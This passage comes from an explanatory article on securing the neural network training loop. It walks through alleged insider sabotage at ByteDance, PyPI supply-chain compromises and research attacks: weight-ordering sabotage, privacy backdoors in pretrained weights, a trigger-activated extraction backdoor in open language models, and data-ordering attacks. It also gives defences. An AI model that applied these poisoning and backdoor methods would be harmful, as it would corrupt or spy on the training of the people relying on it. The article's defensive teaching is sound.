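# Securing the neural network training loop, from initialisation to convergence

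## The training loop, and who can interfere with it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values by repeating a cycle called the training loop. In each cycle, a program feeds the network some examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and changes them all slightly. Training a large model takes many thousands of these cycles, run on hundreds or thousands of processors at once.

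Everything the finished model does depends on what happened in the training loop. Somebody who controls any part of the loop can ruin the model, plant hidden behaviour in it or use it to leak secrets, and the dataset and visible training script may still look normal afterwards. Security work on the loop tries to prevent this interference or, failing that, to establish later what happened during the run.

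### One turn of the loop

Training starts with initialisation, when the program gives every parameter a first value, normally a small random number. A generator produces these numbers from a single integer, the seed, so the same generator with the same seed gives the same starting weights. A team that builds on somebody else's trained model starts with that model's weights instead.

The loop then draws a batch, the group of training examples for one step. In the forward pass the network computes a prediction for each example. The loss is one number for how bad those predictions are. The backward pass goes through the network in reverse, from the loss to the first layer, and applies the chain rule of calculus to get the gradient: for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would grow if that parameter grew. Since the aim is a smaller loss, the update moves each parameter against its gradient:

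w ← w − η·gradient

Here w is a parameter and η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

Few large runs use the rule in its basic form. Adam, a common update rule, scales each step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Those averages and a step counter make up the optimiser state, which carries over from step to step. A change to that state can therefore affect parameter updates for many steps, even if nobody edits the parameters directly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters and the optimiser state, from which training can resume after a crash. A run has converged when further steps no longer lower the loss noticeably, though many large runs stop when the computing budget runs out.

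When a training run uses many processors, each usually holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The processors then combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. They have to wait for one another to do this, so if one never reaches this step, the whole run hangs.

One training step can be worked out by hand for the single-weight model w·x, with input x = 2, target 3 and starting weight w = 1. The forward pass gives 2, so the loss ½(wx − 3)² is 0.5. The gradient is (wx − 3)·x = (−1) × 2 = −2, so raising the weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the update gives w = 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2. The next forward pass gives 2.4, and the loss falls to ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

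Changing one character in the code can flip the gradient's sign. With the sign flipped, the weight goes to 0.8, the prediction goes to 1.6, and the loss rises to ½ × 1.4² = 0.98. Nothing crashes, and no single value looks odd.

Each normal step multiplies the remaining error by 0.6, and each flipped step multiplies it by 1.4. After ten normal steps, the weight is 1.497, close to the correct 1.5. After ten flipped steps, it is about −13 and the loss is above 400, which anybody would notice. But if an attacker flips only one of the ten steps, the weight reaches 1.493, and the run still converges a little later. In a real run, the loss varies from batch to batch anyway, and an engineer who looked at the curve would probably blame the learning rate.

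### What the attacker is after

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by the property the attacker violates. Three of its headings matter most for training.

An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong outputs or, more broadly, makes it differ from the model its owner set out to train. An attack on availability keeps the owner from getting or using a working model in reasonable time; Vassilev describes it in his slides as a disruption of timely and reliable access. An attack on confidentiality extracts information that should have stayed secret, such as training examples, the weights, or the passwords and keys on the training machines. NIST lists these attacks under privacy, a heading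 that also covers copying a model.

Availability attacks can be crude. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes an engineer in Beijing who used his old password, which still worked, to log in to a server cluster that his department had already given up. He entered a command to delete another department's files and left for the day. The command ran for 17 hours before the system's maintainers noticed. It deleted 89 terabytes of training material and models and halted that department's training. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the disk space to run an outsider's model on company hardware. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

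Integrity attacks are harder to notice, and backdoors are the type that testers most easily miss. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a backdoored spam filter might work normally except that it lets through any message containing a certain odd phrase. Ordinary test messages don't contain the phrase, so the filter's measured accuracy doesn't change. Researchers therefore report a separate figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. A backdoored model can score near 100% on this measure and still pass all its owner's normal tests.

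The same method of attack can damage different security properties. Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, under both availability and integrity, and for generative models they list backdoors under both privacy and integrity. In the one-weight example, flipping a sign at every step leaves no usable model, while a small push that settled the weight at 1.6 would leave a working model that is slightly wrong in a direction the attacker chose.

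They also leave out of their taxonomy the design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. That makes sense for a vocabulary of attacks, but an engineer with a failing run has to consider flaws and attacks alike, because she sees the symptom before she knows whether anyone caused it.

### Who can reach which steps

Five sorts of people could interfere with a run, and their reach differs a lot.

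| Who | Steps within reach | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The batch and, through the labels, the loss | No hand in the code or the arithmetic |
| Author of a software dependency | Every step that runs through the package, often the whole loop | Usually doesn't know whose run will load the code |
| Insider | Whatever the account permits: scripts, shared libraries, stored data, seeds, checkpoints | Login records and change histories, if someone reads them |
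| Outsourced training provider | All steps, and the logs too | The customer can test the model on delivery |
| Someone who can disturb the hardware | Forward pass, backward pass, combined gradient, update, anything held in memory | Rough control over which value changes |

The data supplier has the narrowest access to the training loop and, in one way, the safest for an attacker. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. The loop processes the poisoned examples correctly, so a check on the code or the arithmetic will find nothing.

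A dependency is a package of other people's code that the training script loads. It generally runs with the same permissions as the script, so a compromised package can usually access whatever the script can. The attacker behind it often knows little about the particular run, whereas an insider knows its settings, its usual faults, which alarms exist and who checks them.

A customer who outsources training has difficulty verifying how it was done, because the provider produces both the weights and any logs the customer receives. Even a provider with no wish to plant anything in the model could train for fewer steps than the customer paid for and keep the money saved.

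An attacker can disturb the hardware, for instance by changing a chip's voltage or corrupting its memory, so that a calculation comes out wrong. This normally requires physical access to the machine or privileged control of it. Worn or defective chips also make silent errors, so checking the arithmetic is worthwhile even where no one expects an attack.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported an insider attack on its model training in 2024 but has confirmed few details. In a public statement that October, it said an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, as quoted in English by Futurism. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. In an internal notice of 5 November, it told staff that he had written and altered code to attack training jobs in June and July because he was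 dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) quotes the notice in *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026).

Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the incident involved 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said its online business, commercial projects and own large models were unharmed. The company gave no figure for the loss.

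In 2024, there were only rumours about how the intern did it. Wu, writing for the news site TechNode, relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that he had exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models, to get destructive code into the team's shared models. ByteDance did not confirm this.

Much more detailed allegations came two years later. On 12 October 2026 a podcast published an interview with the former intern, Tian Keyu, who by then had founded an AI company. Within 13 hours a group of his former colleagues published a long statement with code excerpts. According to 虎嗅, five of them vouched for it under their own names; *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from iFeng's technology desk (凤凰网科技), puts the number at three. The former colleagues allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected first LlamaGen, a small image-generation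 project, and then Goku, a large video model.

Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) goes through the alleged changes in most detail, and they touch nearly every step of the loop:

- **Inputs.** LlamaGen relied on a separate language model to turn captions into numbers. Somebody mixed random noise into that material and then rescaled it to its original overall size. (Z Finance has the noise in the stored outputs, 虎嗅 in the model's weights.) A monitor that checks only size would miss this: the vectors (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have length 5 and point in quite different directions. The trouble stopped when the project's lead downloaded a fresh copy of the weights.
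- **Data order.** A clock reading in nanoseconds replaced the fixed seed that coordinates which machine reads which examples. Some examples came up again and again, others never, and nobody could repeat a run to look for the fault.
- **Gradients.** Gradient clipping is a routine that shortens gradients above a set length. The altered version doubled them and reported normal values to the log.
- **Update.** On some processes, now and then, the optimiser added the step instead of subtracting it. This is the flipped sign from the one-weight example, applied rarely enough for the copies of the model to drift apart slowly.
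- **Synchronisation.** A process would occasionally skip the exchange of gradients, and all the others would wait for it.
- **Checkpoints.** On loading, zeros replaced invalid values in the weights, so that a run which was already dead went on for days.

Doubling a gradient only sometimes harms training, so this kind of tampering could be hard to notice. In the one-weight example with η = 0.1, doubling speeds up training, and each step cuts the error to a fifth of its previous value. With η = 0.3, an unmodified step multiplies the error by −0.2, but a doubled step multiplies it by −1.4, so the run diverges. The team would see that a learning rate that used to work no longer does.

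The skipped exchanges allegedly had a probability between 1 in 2¹⁸ and 1 in 2²¹ (about 1 in 262,000 and 1 in 2.1 million). At an illustrative rate of 100 such exchanges a second, a process would fail roughly once every 44 minutes at the higher probability and once every six hours at the lower, so a short test on one machine would nearly always pass.

For a while, this could pass for bad luck. 虎嗅 reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 2,100 GPU-days. Z Finance puts the Goku cluster at around a hundred machines. With eight GPUs in each, Meta's rate would mean a stop about every two and a half days, and Z Finance writes that Goku's runs at first broke off every two or three days. Later they lasted only two or three hours, a failure rate twenty to thirty times Meta's. The comparison is rough, because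 a young project fails more often than Meta's did. Still, tracking the failure rate per GPU might have raised suspicion earlier than debugging each crash separately.

The former colleagues say Tian sat in on the debugging meetings and changed his code in response to what they planned to examine next. The search ended on 30 July, when an engineer found the altered data-order code inside the installed copy of PyTorch, the library used for the training. Only Tian and the machine's owners appeared in its login records. The next day the team found a set of scripts in his personal directory.

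All of this is one side's account, as Z Finance points out, and Tian had not answered the technical claims when it wrote. His own account is much more limited. He said on the podcast that he had GPT write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs, and that he used it by hand about five times in some ten days because that intern was shutting down other people's work. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares the competing accounts and finds many points still doubtful. Tian rejects the word "poisoning" and says he never touched anyone else's experiments.

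ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (2024). The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and whose account is relayed in 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as his three years' wages plus the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are additional. The court rejected ByteDance's main claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

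Both sides agree that an intern could get into colleagues' training jobs and disrupt them. That admission alone could support a finding of breach of contract, so the ruling does little to show whether anyone altered seeds, gradients or checkpoints. The admission is still reason enough to limit who can access each training job. An industry insider told Lv, who wrote a 2024 fact check for the news service Yicai, that ByteDance had lacked permission isolation, which keeps one person out of another's work.

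### Four questions a check can answer

Checking a training run requires a run specification to compare it with. This specification is a record, fixed before training, of the code, data, seeds, initial weights, settings and update rule. A check against it can answer one or more of four questions.

1. **Was it the declared code?** This covers the training script and also everything the script loads. By the former colleagues' account, the Goku team's own script was fine and the library underneath it was not.
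2. **Was it the declared data?** The order counts too. A clock reading in place of a seed changes what the model sees without altering a single example.
3. **Was the arithmetic correct?** Given w = 1 and a gradient of −2, the next weight has to be 1.2. Anyone who repeats the step and gets 1.2 where the record has 0.8 knows that something went wrong, though not yet whether a chip or a person did it. Replay, the re-running of recorded parts of a run, rests on this idea.
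4. **Is the model acceptable?** This is a question about behaviour, and only tests on the model can answer it. They must also be tests on the right model. Tian's former colleagues allege that the demonstration he gave them as his own project's work really ran on PixArt, an openly available image generator.

The answers to the first three questions can all be yes while the answer to the fourth is no. Suppose a data supplier changes the target in the one-weight example from 3 to 4 before anybody writes the run specification. The run then uses the declared code and data, and every calculation is correct. The first update takes the weight to 1.4, and the run converges smoothly to 2 instead of the correct 1.5.

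## Fixing the code and the initial weights before the first step

A run specification protects a training run only from changes that come after somebody has fixed it. Much of the security work therefore comes before the first batch, while the team is still choosing its software and the numbers the parameters will start from. In order, the team should:

1. write the run specification;
2. pin every dependency to one exact version and verify the installed files;
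3. fix the seeds;
4. generate the initial weights, or download pretrained ones and check them;
5. hash everything and publish the hash;
6. have a second person repeat the hashing and approve the run.

### The specification and its hash

The whole specification for the one-weight model is input 2, target 3, starting weight 1, learning rate 0.1, the basic update rule, and ten steps. A specification for a real model lists the exact version of the training code, every installed package, the data files, the seeds and the generator that uses them, the learning-rate schedule, and the type and number of processors. The processors matter because they affect the order in which the machine adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

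A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same string. The team hashes each file, writes the results into a list and hashes the list. Publishing that last hash commits the team to the files, because anyone who later receives them can check that they are the ones the team started with.

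Hashing 140 gigabytes of weights at a gigabyte a second takes a little over two minutes. A secret seed is often a number below a few billion, so an outsider could hash every candidate until one matches. Adding a long random string to the seed before hashing prevents this.

Developers should also store the specification securely. NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 guide to secure development of generative models, recommends giving model weights and training pipelines the same protected storage as source code.

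### Compromised packages

Most training code is written in Python, whose package installer, pip, normally downloads from a public repository called the Python Package Index (PyPI). Attackers have repeatedly got malicious versions of machine learning packages into PyPI.

In December 2022, an attacker compromised the nightly build of PyTorch, an experimental version released every day. The build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. The attacker registered a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and pip gave the PyPI version precedence. Anyone who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. When imported, the package collected environment variables, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names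 into addresses. The stable version of PyTorch was unaffected.

Two years later, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a package for training image-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that they first exploited the project's automated build jobs on GitHub and then used a stolen upload token. Four versions (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46) contained malicious code that mined cryptocurrency, according to the security company Socket. The timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) shows that the first stayed online for about 12 hours.

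On 24 March 2026, in one of several such cases that year, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a common interface to many language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for about 40 minutes and collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

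PyTorch Lightning, a framework that runs the training loop for its users, was compromised on 30 April. In an advisory republished in the vulnerability database OSV as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the developer named versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 and described code consistent with credential theft. The developer told users to change all their passwords and keys, rebuild affected machines from a clean state and pin version 2.6.1. On 11 May researchers found malware in version 2.4.6 of the mistralai package, according to LiteLLM, which checked whether its own software used the package. LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October.

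None of these accounts describes a payload that altered a training run. The attackers wanted credentials or computing time. But a stolen cloud key can give an outsider an insider's access, and code that can read a home directory can usually also edit the training library stored there.

### Pinning, and what it misses

Pinning a dependency means naming the one version the run may use, preferably with the hash of its file. pip has a mode that rejects any file whose hash is not on the list. A team that had already pinned earlier, clean versions would have avoided all these releases. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs) was unaffected by the March attack because it used pinned dependencies.

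The list has to include build tools and packages that the training script never imports. The October version of LiteLLM put its code in Python's startup files, so it ran whenever Python started in that environment, even if the program never loaded LiteLLM. LiteLLM believes the March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the build process always installed the newest Trivy without pinning a version or checking a hash, and so picked up a malicious release.

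A container label can also move to a different image. In October, the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build for two and a half hours. A team that had pinned the image's hash would have kept the old image.

The team should also hash the installed files on every machine before each launch. A check at download time would have missed the alleged tampering at ByteDance, because it was in the installed copy of PyTorch. An insider who controls the machine can also tamper with the check, so the reference hashes, and preferably the program that compares them, should be stored where he can't change them.

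Pinning doesn't protect a team that pins a malicious version, but a waiting period reduces that risk. The PyTorch impostor was online for at most six days, and the Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases for half a day or less, so a rule against installing anything less than a week old would have blocked all of them. The rule also delays security fixes by a week, unless somebody makes exceptions for them by hand.

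### What signatures and rebuilds establish

A digital signature on a package shows that the holder of a particular key approved its exact bytes. Provenance is a signed record of the source repository, code version and build job that produced the package. A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the source and get a bit-for-bit identical file. If the file on PyPI differs from the rebuilt one, the package was altered somewhere between the source and PyPI.

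These checks verify different things, as the Ultralytics case showed. For the first two malicious versions, the attackers poisoned a cache of files that the build job reuses to save time. The job then ran normally on the poisoned files and signed the result. Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, whose company had helped build that system, disagreed. As Socket reports, he pointed out that the records were valid and that PyPI had verified them. The records also helped investigators by giving them a signed time and an exact source reference.

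LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private release repository, signed images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. In October the attacker pointed the release process at a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. LiteLLM's own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version, as the company put it, while the official source code on GitHub stayed clean.

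| Malicious release | Signature and provenance | Rebuild from the official source |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first two versions | Valid | Would differ |
| Ultralytics, last two versions | No record from the build job, which the attacker had skipped | Would differ |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No record from the build job, which the attacker had skipped | Would differ |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Valid signature, but the image's build record named the wrong repository | Would differ |

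The October signature was valid, but a program that also compared the recorded repository with the expected name would have rejected the image. Rebuilding does best in the table but takes the most work, because the compiler and all its settings have to be identical and large GPU libraries can take hours to compile.

Rebuilding also fails to remove harmful code that is in the official source, since a faithful rebuild will contain it too. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *(A)iSpy* that signing and reproducible builds authenticate a package but not what it does to the network's numbers once it runs, so a signed extension could still alter gradients during training.

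### Initial weights in a harmful order

Once the software is settled, the team fixes the seeds and generates the initial weights. An attacker who has altered the library that generates them can ruin the network by reordering the random numbers, without changing any of their values.

Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, worked this out for two consecutive layers:

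y = ReLU(B·ReLU(Ax + a) + b)

Here x is the input, A and B are tables of weights (matrices), and a and b are constants called biases. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron is one row of a matrix together with its bias, and it is silent when its output is zero.

The attacker puts the small, mostly negative weights into the upper rows of A, and into the right-hand columns of B. With 2×2 matrices and no biases, it could look like this:

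```
A = [ -0.6  -0.2 ]      B = [ 0.5  -0.2 ]
    [  0.3   0.5 ]          [ 0.3  -0.6 ]
```

For the input (1, 1), the first row of A gives −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second gives 0.8. B multiplies the 0.8 by its right-hand column, giving −0.16 and −0.48, and ReLU turns both into 0. The same happens for any input made of positive numbers, and input data often consists of values between 0 and 1. Training can't fix this, because ReLU is flat below zero, so the gradient for every weight in both matrices is zero.

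When A and B both have the same four numbers in a harmless order, with 0.5 and −0.2 in the first row and −0.6 and 0.3 in the second, they turn (1, 1) into (0.15, 0). One output is above zero, so the network can learn. The weights have the same average and spread in both orders.

A network that learns nothing would make its owner suspicious, so Grosse and colleagues looked for weaker versions of the attack. They first lowered the share of small weights from one half. This gave the attacker little control, because the fully connected networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy after longer training. Shifting the blocks by a few positions worked better, since a shift of four leaves four neurons active. About ten active neurons were enough to learn the easiest task normally, so Grosse and colleagues used shifts of four and eight.

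Accuracy fell from over 98% to about 50% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from over 90% to about 50% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and from 65% to 50% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Guessing would score 10% on each. Fifty networks with different seeds were trained for each setting, so a few unlucky draws can't explain the drop.

The training loss still fell in a way that looked normal. To see whether a victim would find the cause, Grosse and colleagues reviewed 115 questions about failing networks on two programming forums. Most answers pointed to a bug, the data or the model's design. Only four contained advice that might have exposed the attack, and three of those concerned networks that were plainly not learning.

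These results are dated because the networks were tiny and lacked the shortcut connections that carry signals around each layer in today's large models. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to a modern run, but it is still possible to hide damage in the order of the weights.

### Checking the initial weights

The order also makes the attack detectable. Suppose half the entries of a matrix are small. In a 2×2 matrix, two small entries can fill the four positions in six ways, all equally likely in an untampered draw. Only one of these fills the top row, so the sorted arrangement arises by chance once in 6. In a 4×4 matrix, eight small entries can fill the sixteen positions in 16!/(8!·8!) = 12,870 ways, so the chance is 1 in 12,870. For an 8×8 matrix it is about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and for real layers, which are far bigger, it is smaller still.

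The strictest check is to regenerate the weights from the committed seed on a second machine and compare hashes. This takes about as long as the original generation and detects a change to any single weight. The second machine needs the same random number generator and software version, because a seed can produce different numbers after an upgrade. Its packages must also be independently verified. If both machines run the same altered library, they will produce weights in the same bad order and the hashes will match.

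The best time for an exact comparison is before the first training step. Grosse and colleagues found that seemingly identical training runs differed by up to 2% in accuracy only because of how GPUs split up the work, so a final model is much harder to compare than a starting one.

Checking the average of each row and column takes one pass over the weights and needs no seed. In the network Grosse and colleagues used for MNIST, each row of A had 784 entries. Averages of 784 untampered draws typically stray from zero by 1/28, or 0.036, of the weights' standard deviation. In a sorted matrix, the upper rows average −0.8 standard deviations, more than 20 times as far from zero. The columns of A look normal because each contains as many large entries as small ones. In B, the rows look normal and the columns do not, so the check must cover both rows and columns. An attacker who knows about the check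 can search for a harmful arrangement with inconspicuous averages. The same paper describes an attack on small networks that searches for harmful weights directly and keeps only their overall size constant.

The team can also run a test batch through the network and count the neurons that output zero for every example. This takes one forward pass and detects such neurons whatever arrangement of weights caused them. Some neurons also output zero for every example in networks that haven't been tampered with, so the count is of little use until the team compares it with counts from a few networks initialised with fresh seeds. The check also misses weights that do harm in other ways.

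Finally, whoever picks the seed can try thousands and keep one that gives training a bad start, and every hash will still match. They could never find a large layer with fully sorted weights this way, but they could find a poor initialisation. The team can prevent such a search by deriving the seed from a public random number drawn after it has committed to the rest of the specification.

### Starting from a downloaded model

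Many teams start from somebody else's trained weights, which they can't regenerate from a seed. If the weights are stored in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, the file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call other functions. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore run any program the attacker chooses, before anyone has used the model. Scanners look for suspicious calls, but attackers have found ways past them.

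The safetensors format stores only a description of each array followed by the raw numbers, so the file contains nothing to execute. PyTorch has also restricted what its own loading function accepts by default since version 2.6, released in 2025. The restricted mode existed earlier, but a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 let a crafted file run code anyway. Some models also need Python code that comes in the same download, and a safe weight file doesn't make that code safe. The team should read and pin it like any other dependency.

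In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies advised organisations in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before tuning or deploying them. This zone can be a machine with no stored passwords and no internet connection, where the team converts the model file to a safe format and hashes the result.

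Model signing is the equivalent of package signing for weights. The publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, so the recipient can tell whether anyone has replaced a file since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The signature shows who published the weights, but it doesn't protect the recipient if the publisher is the attacker.

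*Privacy Backdoors* (Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr, 2024) showed how an attacker can build pretrained weights that capture the data their next owner trains them on. The idea works even for a single neuron with two inputs, which outputs ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). If the attacker sets both weights to 1 and b to −2.5, the neuron outputs 0 unless its inputs add up to more than 2.5. A private training example of (2, 1) would then activate it.

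The gradient for each weight is the matching input multiplied by a number δ, and the gradient for b is δ itself. Suppose the attacker has arranged the later layers so that δ is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update subtracts 2 from the first weight, 1 from the second and 1 from b. The attacker knows the original values, so they can later take the trained model and divide the changes in the weights by the change in b to recover the private example, (2, 1). The new weights are −1 and 0, and b is −3.5, so the neuron is now inactive for every positive input and later examples can't overwrite what it has stored.

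If two examples in the same batch activate the neuron, the attacker gets a blend of them. This simple division also fails with Adam, because Adam scales each parameter's step separately. Feng and Tramèr still recovered individual training examples from image and text models.

Their attacker reads the trained weights, so keeping those private gives some protection. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhexin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that doesn't need them. The publisher of an open language model trains it to repeat the queries it learned from when it receives a special instruction. After a company trains the model further on its own data, the publisher uses that instruction to extract the company's queries. In a realistic setting, the attack extracted up to 76.3% of 5,000 training queries word for word.

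Checking a hash or signature would not reveal either trap. Counting silent neurons may reveal candidates for the first kind, although ordinary pretrained models also contain some. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds noise, restricts what either trap can capture but reduces accuracy somewhat. For sensitive data, the choice of publisher matters more than any test on the file.

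### A second person's approval

Once the code, seeds and weights are in place, the team computes the final hash and somebody else approves it. LiteLLM had a similar rule, under which one engineer started a release and a special account, locked to a device in the office, approved it. Earlier in the week of the October attack, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve releases. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reconstructs what followed, based on the company's report.

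On 27 May an employee had accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one. On 10 October the attacker used it to get an access token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens. Eleven days later, he started the malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

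One person used both accounts. The approver of a training run should therefore confirm it with a physical security key, which a stolen token can't replace. She should also build the environment and regenerate the weights on her own machine, then approve the hash as well as the name of the run, because in October the name and version number looked right but the contents came from another repository. The program that launches the run can then refuse to start unless the hash on every machine matches the one she approved.

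## Protecting the order of the data and other random choices

A training program keeps making random choices after the starting weights are set. At every step, it picks the examples for the batch, and it may also alter them slightly and switch off some of the network's neurons for that step. All these choices come from a random number generator, so anyone who can influence the generator, or the code that uses its numbers, can change what the model learns without changing the dataset or its hash.

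### Why training assumes a random order

The team wants to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, but computing the gradient of that loss at every step would take far too long. In stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" means random, they instead update the weights using the gradient of one batch at a time. If every batch is equally likely to come next, the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, although the gradient of any single batch can be far from it.

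Take a dataset of two batches and a model with one weight, w:

L₁ = ½(w − 1)²  and  L₂ = 2(w + 1)²

The gradients are w − 1 and 4(w + 1). The average loss is lowest at w = −0.6. At w = 0 the gradients are −1 and 4, so a step on batch 1 alone would move the weight away from −0.6.

Most programs shuffle the dataset at the start of each epoch (one pass through all the training examples) and then work through the shuffled list. Since each batch then appears exactly once per epoch, the order might seem unimportant. It matters because the first update moves the weight, and the program computes the next gradient from the new position. Starting at w = 0 with η = 0.1:

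- **Batch 1, then batch 2.** The weight moves to 0.1, where the gradient of L₂ is 4.4. It ends at 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34.
- **Batch 2, then batch 1.** The weight moves to −0.4, where the gradient of L₁ is −1.4. It ends at −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use a general formula for an epoch of N batches:

w_end = w − η·Σⱼ gⱼ + η²·Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + terms of order N³η³

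Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on batch j at the starting weight, and Hⱼ is the second derivative of that loss, the rate at which the gradient changes with the weight. The single sum is the same for any order of the batches. The double sum covers every pair of batches, with k the earlier of the two, so its value depends on which came first.

In the example, H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 4. The single sum takes the weight to −0.1 × (−1 + 4) = −0.3 in either order. The double sum adds 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 if batch 1 comes first, and 0.01 × 1 × 4 = +0.04 if batch 2 comes first. The weight therefore ends at −0.34 or −0.26, and the second-order term accounts for the whole difference.

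The match is exact only because the losses are quadratic and there are two steps. A real epoch can have thousands of batches, and the leftover terms may not be small, so the formula is more useful for explaining why order matters than for predicting how much. It also shows that lowering the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the main step tenfold and the gap between the two orders a hundredfold.

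Teams rarely check that the order was random. A reviewer can see that the script includes a shuffling step, but inspecting the order can't prove tampering, because a random shuffle could have produced any order. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the sampling code, the distributed storage manager and the software that prefetches batches as places where an attacker could change the order before the data reaches the model.

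### Sorting the data to stop the model learning

The attacker in the paper sees the data on its way to the model but has no access to the model. During the first epoch, he passes the data on in its normal order, keeps a copy, and trains his own small network on the same batches. From the second epoch, he uses his network's losses to estimate which examples are hard for the victim's model, and sorts the data accordingly. The paper tests ordering the data by rising loss, by falling loss, and in two patterns that alternate between easy and hard examples.

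An attacker can manipulate the data order in three ways. Reordering changes the sequence of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves examples between batches but still uses each one once per epoch. Replacement repeats some examples and leaves others out. The table gives the test accuracies for reordering and reshuffling with batches of 32, as ranges over the four sorting orders.

| Dataset | Random order | Reordered batches | Reshuffled examples |
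|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (news articles by topic) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The reshuffling figures understate the attack's effect. Each comes from the run's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still copying the data. In almost all later epochs, the image models did little better than guessing.

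Reshuffling does more damage because a random batch averages out its examples. For a model with one weight and normally distributed gradients, Shumailov and colleagues prove that sorting from the largest gradient to the smallest raises the expected order-dependent term if

σ/μ ≥ √π·(M/m − 1)

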